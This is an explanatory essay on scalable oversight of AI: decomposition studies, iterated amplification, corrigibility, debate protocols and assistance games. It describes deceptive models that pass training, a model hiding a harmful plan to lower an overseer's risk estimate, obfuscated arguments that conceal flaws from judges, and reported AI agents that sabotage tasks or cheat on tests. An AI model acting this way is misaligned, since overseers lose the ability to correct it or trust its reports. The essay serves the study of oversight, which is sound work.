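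Other mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, Ebert called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". He meant that they were immature adults, but the clues to this, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, were scattered through the review. The second expert could reply only with quotes of about 200 characters, and the judges had no way to find the rest.

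They also failed to notice when evidence was missing. In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political* message had reached the world despite a ban in China. Every smaller claim seemed to support this, but the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic view of history had spread. Seeing the gap required close attention to how the steps fitted together, and the second expert could not point it out by quoting the review. Ought proposed, but had not yet tested, letting experts explain their objections, training the judges and making the steps smaller, which would require larger trees. The next section describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which nobody can find the faulty step even though the argument as a whole is wrong.

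### A scam divided into gardening questions

Language models can now split questions into subtasks themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and people recruited online. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and gave each of its answers a confidence score. It passed the subtasks that scored below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, to a person. The model then combined all the answers into one.

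The test covered 122 questions on which the model had been unusually unsure. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for most of the question sets. For people, it uses the majority answer:

| Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 0% | 18% |
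| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Is this AI tutor manipulating the user? (Hidden Agenda) | 57% | – | 0% |
| Is this AI agent sabotaging its task? (SHADE-Arena) | 17% | – | 0% |
| Is this AI assistant lying? (Web of Lies) | 100% | – | 0% |

Splitting worked best when answering a question required a series of separate facts. For example, to find a politician who joined a council in the year two other events happened, one can look up when each event happened and when each council member joined, then compare the dates. On these questions, the model passed almost half the subtasks to people, who could search the web for the missing facts.

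The improvement on stories is less impressive than it looks, because the model did all but 0.5% of those subtasks itself and was right just as often without splitting the question. The improvement on very hard questions consists of two correct answers, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles.

On science questions, people had to consider several expert constraints at once, such as the shape of a molecule and how to make it, and splitting the questions into parts separated those constraints. Sometimes the model answered every part with a confidence of at least 0.9 and reached the wrong conclusion without asking anyone for help. On some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the hardest part, because it created no subtask for working out which statements could be true together.

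The results on deception were the worst. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. Asked whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious, the model wrote ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all confidently, but none covered whether the agent was doing something it shouldn't. Each subtask may have been answered well, but together the answers addressed a different question from the original one. The book model had the same weakness when it summarised passages without knowing what anyone would ask.

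Each deception set had at most ten questions, and the participants were not experts, so the exact percentages mean little. The study also let the model split the question, which reversed the roles in Christiano's scheme. A person asked to look for manipulation might well have split it more sensibly, but a model that learned to imitate that person's subquestions could still make the same mistake.

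Across all 122 questions, splitting did not help individual participants. On questions the model got right by itself, their accuracy was 36% with splitting and 44% without. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy was 21% with splitting and 19% without. Neither difference was significant.

### Keeping the question in view

Xu and colleagues suggested telling the model what kind of judgement it had to support. Several of them joined a larger follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which covered 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans, bias and deception. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, now had to state the overall objective before splitting a question and explain how each subtask related to it. It could split unresolved subtasks again. It then combined the answers, and the person reviewed the result.

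People's overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it, using the most common answer from three people. But the average hides a problem:

| | People alone | People with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People's accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini got right. They became more accurate mainly by agreeing with the model more often, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy on unsafe detailed plans, for example, was 84.9% with subtasks and 89.7% without.

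One reason may be that the model had already filled in most of the answers. In a set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the subtasks in advance, and in most sessions it left none for the person to answer from scratch, so people were mostly checking its work. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to work with or without help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

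This matters for amplification because the next model would learn any mistakes that people accepted from the copies. On 13.2% of all the questions, people working alone were right and Gemini was wrong, so they did have something to add. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 76.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, or showing them evidence without a verdict. In earlier fact-checking research, people who saw only the evidence relied on the model more appropriately.

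### When splitting helps a model by itself

Splitting can also cost a model effort without improving its answers. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports these results for three of them:

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 33.1% | 106 |
| Reason step by step | 93.2% | 396 |
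| Plan the subtasks, then solve them | 92.7% | 468 |

Writing out the reasoning made a very large difference. Planning the subtasks first used 18% more text than ordinary step-by-step reasoning and was no more accurate. A model can consider the whole of each problem at once because the problems are short, so these results provide little evidence about tasks too large for that.

Where to cut also matters. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes splitting that people fix in advance from splitting that involves a model. A fixed plan suits familiar work, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing a program. The model doesn't have to plan, and designers can add checks for known weaknesses, but the plan can't adapt to an unusual case. The program that cut up books had this limitation, since it made the same kind of cuts in a mystery as in a memoir.

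*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025) uses mathematics to look for good ways to divide a task. It describes the task as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy, measures how complex they are and uses this to choose the parts. On Spider, a test in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries, this scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than a method that explores several lines of reasoning. The approach only works if the task can be written as constraints, which is natural for a database query or a timetable but much harder for judging whether a tutor is being manipulative.

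### Training on answers that pass a check

Current language models also learn from answers that took extra work to produce, so their training looks a lot like amplification followed by distillation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for many problems. The system keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer and trains the model on them. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

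Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem in 10% of its attempts. If it tries 20 times, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The model is therefore much more capable with 20 attempts than with one, just as a human with several copies of X should be more capable than one copy. Training on the correct solutions makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt.

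Unlike Christiano's scheme, STaR needs something outside the model to pick out the correct attempts. STaR uses a known answer, and for a program the check may be a set of tests. Without a check, the system might choose the most common answer. But if the model makes the same mistake in 40% of its attempts, the most common answer is likely to be wrong, and training would reinforce it. In this respect STaR is closer to the game-playing programs of the previous section.

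*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that this kind of self-improvement works best when checking takes little effort. Some methods need less outside information. CURE, for example, learns to write both programs and tests for them from the results of running them together, without being given a correct program. Models can also improve up to a point by training repeatedly on their own outputs, without any new data.

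Even with a perfect check on its solutions, a model may not keep learning to solve harder problems. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested this with problems in a small language for transforming strings. A program could easily create the problems and check every solution exactly, but the model found them hard to solve. Training on its own correct solutions over several rounds improved the model. But when both models had many attempts, the original overtook the trained one in every training run. Training had made the model better at producing solutions it could already find occasionally, but had not extended what it could find with enough attempts.

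The paper calls this "amplification", but Christiano uses the word for something more ambitious. An amplified human is supposed to combine several answers into one that a single copy might never find, however often it tried. The experiment didn't split problems and combine answers in this way, so it doesn't show that Christiano's version would stop improving too. But repeated training on a model's own best answers was not enough by itself to keep the model improving, at least on these problems.

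### When no one person can check the answer

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that the usual training methods all assume people can judge the answers or write a program to check them. They think splitting a task is a good solution when the task divides easily. For questions that need expertise from several fields, they propose dividing the checking among specialists instead.

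Suppose an AI system has to choose one of four possible diagnoses. No doctor knows enough to make the diagnosis, but a heart specialist can say whether the patient has the heart condition on the list. For each patient, the researchers pick one of the four diagnoses at random and ask the relevant specialist about it. If the specialist says yes, they know the answer; otherwise, they have ruled out one diagnosis. Ruling one out is still useful because a system that is always right never chooses that diagnosis, while a system that is wrong chooses it a third of the time.

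With K possible answers, if the system avoids the ruled-out answer in a share *q* of cases, its accuracy can be estimated as

accuracy = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

If there are four possible diagnoses and the system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Each "no" carries less information than a full diagnosis, so at this level of accuracy the researchers would need almost four times as many "no"s as full diagnoses to get an equally precise estimate.

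Yin and colleagues used these estimates to choose between designs for an AI system, and its performance improved. A formula combined the specialists' verdicts, so the specialists never had to see how they fitted together. This avoids the problem that Ought's judges had with gaps between steps. But the method requires a fixed list of possible answers and a reliable specialist for each one, so it can't be used to judge something open-ended like the summary of a novel.

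## What can go wrong as amplification is repeated

Suppose a question splits into 1,000 yes-or-no steps, and the final answer is right only if every step is. Each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability that all the steps succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs contain a mistake. One remedy is to ask three copies of the model at each step and take the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two copies are wrong. If the copies' errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.3%.

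The remedy works this well only if the three copies make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model do not. They learned from the same examples and have the same internal settings, so a question that misleads one copy will often mislead the others. Voting removes the mistakes that come from random variation between attempts, but not the ones that every copy makes. This table keeps each copy's error rate at one in 1,000 and varies how many of those errors all the copies share:

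| Share of errors common to all copies | Runs with a mistake, majority of three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 39% |
| All | 63% |

Asking 100 copies instead of three would barely improve the results in the last three rows, and in iterated amplification the next model would also learn the mistakes the copies share.

### Good people in a bad bureaucracy

These mistakes are accidents. Yudkowsky (2018) argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the whole system could also end up pursuing something that nobody in it wants. He published the piece with Christiano's replies inserted.

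Yudkowsky's argument starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. If the room orders a meal, the person inside doesn't influence the choice, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Christiano described a tree of people who each work for one day, pass questions to one another and never see the whole problem. Yudkowsky thinks these people's good intentions might have as little effect on the result as the person in the room has on the choice of meal.

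Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. Suppose each person in the tree starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. The tree may never invent the technique, because nobody in it can grasp the ideas. Or it may invent the technique by passing symbols around according to rules. Then the people are running a program they don't understand, and they can't tell whether it is doing good or harm. If that program is much smarter than they are and searches for answers they will approve of, Yudkowsky expects it to manipulate them. The subtasks about weeds and ground cover in the previous section are a small example of how people can work on reasonable subtasks without seeing what the subtasks do together, since none of them mentioned the tutor's scam.

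Christiano agrees that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful process, and he does not argue that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular pressures, such as a reward for looking good, that push a system towards outcomes people don't want. His plan is to start with weak agents that are free of these pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such pressures, and repeat. When a reader accused him of claiming to have already removed the pressures, Christiano answered that removing them was the goal. He listed some that remained, including ideas that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, and people who behave harmfully in rare situations.

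They also disagree about how much people can understand in a short time. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. A commenter suggested that the length of each turn matters. Scientists with a week each could spend a day or two learning what others had found and then add to it, but if they had only ten minutes each, none of them could hold enough of the problem in mind, however many there were. Another participant replied that people can divide knowledge as well as work. If a theory has to satisfy two constraints, a different person can be responsible for each.

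### Imitating a person almost perfectly

Yudkowsky finds imitation the most interesting part of amplification. Suppose designers reward an AI system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program works, but not that it does nothing else. The program might also make the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, because it would write only what the programmer would have written.

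Exact imitation is difficult. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Similarly, a model that imitated people perfectly would need all their abilities in addition to its own. Yudkowsky concludes that designers would need an extremely capable system, and a reason to trust it, before they could begin. They could settle for an imitation that people can't tell from the original, but this would rule out only the faults that people can detect.

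Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would be faithful, and asking a real person whenever the predictions differed. Yudkowsky estimated that eliminating the bad predictors could take 14 million answers, each requiring a day of someone's thought. Christiano believed that a few answers per bad predictor might be enough. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly rule out a method.

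Christiano hopes for two techniques that might let an imperfect copy make many mistakes without working against anyone, so he does not rely on perfect imitation. The first is *informed oversight*, in which a smarter overseer sees enough of the model's reasoning to tell when it chose an action for a hidden purpose. The second is a way to find the situations in which a model would behave very badly, or to show that there are none. He considers both hard problems, separate from whether amplification works.

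### Corrigible models and their successors

In the off-switch game, a robot accepts correction because it is uncertain what the human wants. In amplification, overseers try to train the model directly to be corrigible, meaning that it should help people understand and correct it even where it is wrong about what they want.

Learning to avoid what people would regard as a catastrophe may be much easier than learning everything they value. A commenter on the exchange imagined humans working as assistants to aliens. The humans would get many alien tastes wrong, but they could probably learn what the aliens would regard as a catastrophe and avoid it. The commenter doubted this at first but later found it plausible.

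Christiano's larger claim is that there is a broad *basin of corrigibility*. A model that is corrigible enough helps its overseers find its remaining faults and keep them out of its successor, so small faults shrink from one round to the next instead of growing.

An invented example shows what this requires. Suppose a model resists correction in some share of situations, and each round of training adds another 2 percentage points. The overseers use copies of the model to look for these faults. The more faults the copies have, the less help they give:

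| Faulty situations before the round | Share of faults the overseers fix | Faulty situations after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 24% | 2% | 25.5% |

The basin in this example is everything below 20%. A model that starts there moves towards 5% and stays there, while one that starts above 20% gets worse every round. If the overseers could fix nothing, there would be no basin, and even a perfect model would reach 20% after ten rounds. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the argument is largely about whether the basin is wide enough for imperfect training to produce a model that starts inside it.

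Christiano thinks a model can probably be trained to be corrigible. He compares this to breeding animals for docility, which should be far easier than breeding them to care about one complicated goal. He also expects the overseer to be at least about as capable as the model it is training, because each round starts from the previous one. Yudkowsky's objection about imitation applies here too, since the first model in the series has to be trustworthy before it can help with the second.

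### What would change their minds

To settle the disagreement about decomposition, Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and trying them. Inventing a training technique was not a practical test in 2018, because machine learning systems couldn't develop new algorithms. He also said that if someone convincingly argued that either informed oversight or reliable training was impossible, he would mostly accept that his approach was doomed.

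Yudkowsky said that he would start to take a practical interest in amplification if he believed all of the following:

- Developers could build systems able to imitate people, and amplified groups of people, before someone else's unaligned AI ended the world.
- The imitations would keep the people's good character despite being imperfect.
- Together they would be capable enough to make a decisive difference, and their good intentions would still govern what the whole system did.
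- Developers could either trust one such imitator or pick out the honest ones from many, with roughly 100 vetted people and a slowdown closer to 20 times than a million.

AI systems have since learned to do original mathematical research, but this does not settle the argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a main driver of recent progress is training on rewards that a program can check, such as tests and formal proofs. That progress shows that a model can learn very difficult things, but Yudkowsky's doubt was about whether many brief consultations could add up to the same understanding under human control.

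### When the distilled model learns something else

Even if the amplified human always gave good answers, X might learn something other than what its designers intended. The permutation in the earlier example was a single loop through eight numbers, so 13 applications had the same effect as 5. If every permutation in training were like this, X could learn to subtract 8 from the number of applications and would match every training answer. This shortcut can fail on a permutation with one loop of five numbers and another of three. For a number in the loop of five, X would work out 5 applications instead of 13 and answer that the number returns to its starting place, when it actually lands three places further on.

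A model's goals could go wrong in the same way. Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is the question of whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective. For imitative amplification, this is the question of whether HCH is safe. *Inner alignment* is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues that objective at all. The worst case is a *deceptive* model, which has some other goal and gives the answers its trainers want only because this helps it get through training. Its answers in training could be identical to an honest model's, so comparing them with the amplified human's answers would not reveal the deception.

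In an interview that a commenter quotes in the 2018 discussion, Yudkowsky points to human evolution as evidence that this could happen. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people have hundreds of other goals instead. Christiano answers that evolution made no effort to prevent this. Developers can train a model in situations where the intended goal and other possible goals would lead to different actions, or where the model appears to be unobserved.

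There is some evidence that what a model learns can affect its behavior far beyond its training tasks. Li and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models learned to cheat on slightly faulty programming exercises and then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to programming. The reward was faulty in those experiments, so distillation alone did not cause the failures.

### Inspecting the model or training it to pass

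Hubinger considers two additions to imitative amplification that might catch or prevent such failures. In *intermittent oversight*, an amplified human inspects the model before each new version becomes the target for imitation. The inspector uses *transparency tools*, which partly reveal how the model works internally, and searches for inputs that make it misbehave.

Inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a model that has become deceptive might start to hide it. The inspector is at least as capable as the systems the model has learned to imitate. But the model may have found more efficient methods of its own, as it must for the scheme to be practical, and these could make it stronger than the inspector. Hiding a fault may also be easier than finding one. And since the inspector's assistants are earlier versions of the same model, they may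 share its faults.

Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception. A *myopic* model evaluates each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and ignores what happens afterwards, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone for a later benefit. A model that took consequences into account might, for instance, give people simpler and less useful answers because this would make those people easier to predict and so easier to imitate. Hubinger expected myopia to be relatively easy to verify, but this depends on transparency tools that can show what a model's answers are based on.

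The other addition, *relaxed adversarial training*, makes the inspection part of the training. In its simplest form, the model learns to minimise

(difference from the amplified human's answer) + λ × (overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This has to steer the model away from deception throughout training, so that there is never a deceptive model to catch. It works only if some model can both imitate HCH and convince the overseer that it is harmless.

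The model may learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe. Suppose the training penalty is λ times the overseer's estimate of the risk, and that estimate is 20%. If the model gives up a harmful plan and the estimate falls to 1%, the penalty falls by 0.19λ. The penalty falls by the same amount if the model keeps the plan but hides it well enough to get the same 1% estimate. Training against the overseer also takes much more of the overseer's time, though it may produce models that are more likely to pass inspection.

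When X learns from ratings instead of imitation, it already has an incentive to fool the rater, and Hubinger warns that it might try to fool the inspector too. But training for approval could also make copies of the model more useful to the inspector. Hubinger does not say which effect would be larger.

### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

All these checks depend on an overseer who can find faults with the help of other models. Experiments on *AI safety via debate*, a related 2018 proposal, suggest that this can fail even when everyone helping knows there is a fault. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The honest debater is meant to lead the judge to the weak point in the other's argument, so that the judge needs to check only that small part.

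Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried this with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test, and they also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to ensure that the real problems were hard for them. The researchers fixed several tricks that dishonest debaters used. One was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, they let the other side question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, about what it meant. But they found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can find the mistake.

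They give a general recipe. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend the false claim that a bridge will hold, and nobody in the debate knows whether its steel is high-grade. The debater makes two claims:

1. The steel is high-grade.
2. If the steel is high-grade, the bridge will hold.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If the steel is poor, the first is false and the second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. If the steel is high-grade, the second is false, because the bridge will fail anyway. When the steel is equally likely to be poor or high-grade, the honest debater can't say which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then defends each claim with two more, using a new fact that nobody knows. For the first claim, they might say that if the supplier passed its last inspection, the steel is high-grade, and that if that statement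 is true, the steel is high-grade. When the steel is high-grade, both of these are true. When it is poor, exactly one is false, and which one depends on the inspection. Every later split works the same way, so a true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

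A judge couldn't just distrust long arguments in which every step has to be right, because honest arguments in the experiments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater could also claim, as an honest one would, that there must be a mistake somewhere in the opponent's argument. The judge couldn't rely on whether an argument matched the debater's real reasons either, because an expert may know an answer from long experience with similar problems and still have to build a quite different argument for someone without that experience.

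The theory behind debate assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the false step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

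### The same problem in a tree of questions

According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent problem for amplification is a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer. The human can't always tell a bad decomposition from a good one without working through the entire tree.

Suppose someone asks whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The human divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and asks copies of X whether each range contains a factor. X can't find the factor, so its best answer is always "no", which is right for 999 of the 1,000 ranges. The human combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime.

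Each answer is as reliable as a step in the first calculation, but no runs succeed here, compared with 37% there. Voting can't help, because every copy gives the same sensible answer. X could report that it is only 99.9% sure each time, which would warn the human that the answers might not combine into a correct conclusion. But a correct argument with 1,000 equally uncertain steps would come with the same warning.

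The human could answer this question with a fast test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano offer the example only as a simple illustration. The problem is more serious when a model's answer relies on patterns it learned from data and has no short explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly says that an argument can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in steps a person could check.

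### Paying for mistakes that someone can point to

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that nobody has to find the hidden flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
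2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, and earns a reward if the new probabilities bear this out.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
5. At the end, a human judges one simple claim. The prover earns more the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover correctly said in which direction.

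The prover gains whatever the estimator loses. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one, and it will probably be a true one, for which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

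The guarantee has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to mistakes, explained below. An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims, and whose argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows, expects to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

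(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. One that is right 60% of the time can be held to about 0.0023 plus η. Honesty pays better, but the difference is small, so training would need many debates to detect it.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, so it doesn't give developers a practical way to build one. They would have to hope that training finds it. The estimator must also adapt whenever the prover changes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update of the prover. Its size grows with *q* · 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but more than 10 billion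 for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that the human's final judgements are correct. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An argument is *ρ-stable* if small chances of error in its subclaims can't add up to much. Whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. Here are three arguments with 99 subclaims each:

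| Argument | Wrong subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if ε is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies show that a drug works, and 66 of 99 do | 17 | About 4 | 0.4% |
| Most studies show that a drug works, and 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 | 5% |
| A proof in which all 99 steps are necessary | 1 | 99 | 9.9% |

These limits do not assume that errors are independent, so they hold even if copies of one model make all their mistakes together. Voting lacks this protection. A human who combines subanswers in a stable way can tolerate some shared mistakes. But each level of the tree multiplies the limit by ρ. If ρ is 4 and the error rate at the bottom is 0.1%, the limit is 6.4% after three levels, and after five it guarantees nothing. The search for a factor has a ρ of 1,000, because a factor in any one range changes the answer.

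Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments only to accept true claims. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument for a false claim, but may also defeat one for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for safety, since the protocol can't distinguish the two cases. They suggest that developers might use computer-checked proofs for mathematics, where every step matters, and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is unknown how many important questions have stable arguments.

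Li and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent first calculates how sensitive the argument is, and if it is too sensitive, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. The prover and opponent repeat this until a human can check the remaining claim.

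If the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support a false conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the prover, and 300 debates have about a 99% chance. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³, or about 970,000, claims. The opponent doesn't need to know which claim is false, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

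Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only through questions and answers. The number of questions must grow roughly as ρᵈ. For a proof with 99 necessary steps at each of three levels, asking that many questions is no better than checking the whole proof, so these protocols still cannot handle obfuscated arguments of that kind in practice.

Both papers are purely theoretical. Earlier experiments with language models gave some evidence that ordinary debate helps weaker judges, but there appears to be no published test of prover-estimator debate or its successor with real models. Such a test would have to show that training finds a good estimator and that provers learn to give stable arguments when they exist.

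## One task, two proposals: designing a transit system

Researchers have tested the two proposals on such different tasks that the results are hard to compare, but an example in the 2018 amplification paper suits both. A city has two designs for its public transport, and someone has to decide which is better. Christiano and colleagues reject two simpler ways to train an AI system to make this decision. The system could imitate experts' judgments, but those may be far from the best possible. It could also learn from how transit systems turn out, but each result would take about ten years to arrive.

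Suppose that one design is a tram line and the other is a network of buses:

| | Tram | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time saved per year | 5 million hours | 3 million hours |
| People newly within walking distance of a stop | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per year | $45 million | $40 million |

If an hour is worth $10, the choice depends on the yearly value of bringing one more person within reach of a stop. The tram is better if that value is below $375, the buses are better if it is above $375, and the designs are equally good at $375.

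### What the planner's choices reveal

In the assistance game, the human is the city's chief planner and the robot is an assistant that drafts plans. The reward parameter θ contains the weight the planner gives to everything that matters, such as travel time, reliability, noise and cost. To keep the example small, suppose the assistant already knows every weight except the value of reaching one more person. It thinks this is either $200 or $600, with even odds. The designs are then worth:

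| Value of reaching one person | Tram | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $9 million | $2 million |
| $600 | $17 million | $26 million |

The assistant drafts a bus route, and the planner adds a detour through an outlying housing estate. The detour brings 1,000 more people within reach of a stop, but the delay to other passengers costs $400,000 a year. The detour produces a net gain of $200,000 a year if the planner values access at $600 per person a year, and a net loss of $200,000 if the value is $200. A noisily rational planner, with a β of 5 when amounts are in millions of dollars, would add the detour 73% of the time at the higher value and 27% at the lower. Seeing the detour therefore raises the assistant's probability for the $600 value from 50% to 73%.

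The assistant could also learn from the city's existing transport. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah describes work on robots that infer what people want from the state they have left the world in. A robot might see that rich countries put a lot of effort into feeding their own citizens and spend little on feeding others, and conclude that they care only slightly about hunger elsewhere. Shah says this may not be the lesson designers wanted, but it is in some sense an accurate account of how those countries act. Similarly, if a city runs few night buses, the assistant might conclude that night workers matter little, when they may just have had little say in how the service was planned.

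Deciding what belongs in θ is also hard. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP (2021) that many failures come from missing features, meaning things people care about that the system cannot represent. If θ has no entry for the harm that construction does to shops, the assistant will attribute the planner's objection to something else, such as noise. He also described two ways to interpret θ. It could be a fixed account of what people would want overall, though it is doubtful that anyone knows this at the start, or it could be closer to how someone feels from day to day, which changes. The planner may know whether they want a detour without knowing how much a whole city should give up for its outlying districts.

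The planner's preferences also differ from the city's. Russell (2020) notes in *2020 Progress Report* that making decisions on behalf of many people raises questions that moral philosophers and social scientists have studied for millennia. A new tram line can also change what people want, because they move close to it and come to depend on it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences change in response to the players' past actions.

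### When to ask and when to act

Before the detour, the assistant's best guess was the buses, which were worth $14 million on average, compared with $13 million for the tram. If asking revealed the planner's true value, the assistant would choose the right design each time and earn $17.5 million on average, so the question was worth $3.5 million a year. After the detour, the question is worth about $1.9 million, because the chance that the buses are the wrong choice has fallen to 27%. That is still far more than a meeting costs, so the assistant should ask.

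It can start work before it gets the answer. If both designs need the same new interchange at the central station, it can draw that up first. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, argues that this kind of planning is a main advantage of assistance games over *reward learning*, in which one part of a system works out what people want and another part then acts on the result.

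On TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. It can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie. A reward-learning system can't make this plan, because the part that acts treats its information about Alice as fixed and can't plan to learn more.

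Combining learning with action also helps the robot choose its questions. A system whose only job is to learn Alice's preferences has a reason to ask where she would hide if Martians landed, because the answer is part of what she wants. An assistant that predicts what it will have to do can postpone that question until a landing is expected. Similarly, the transit assistant does not need to ask about the colour of the tram seats before anyone has chosen a tram.

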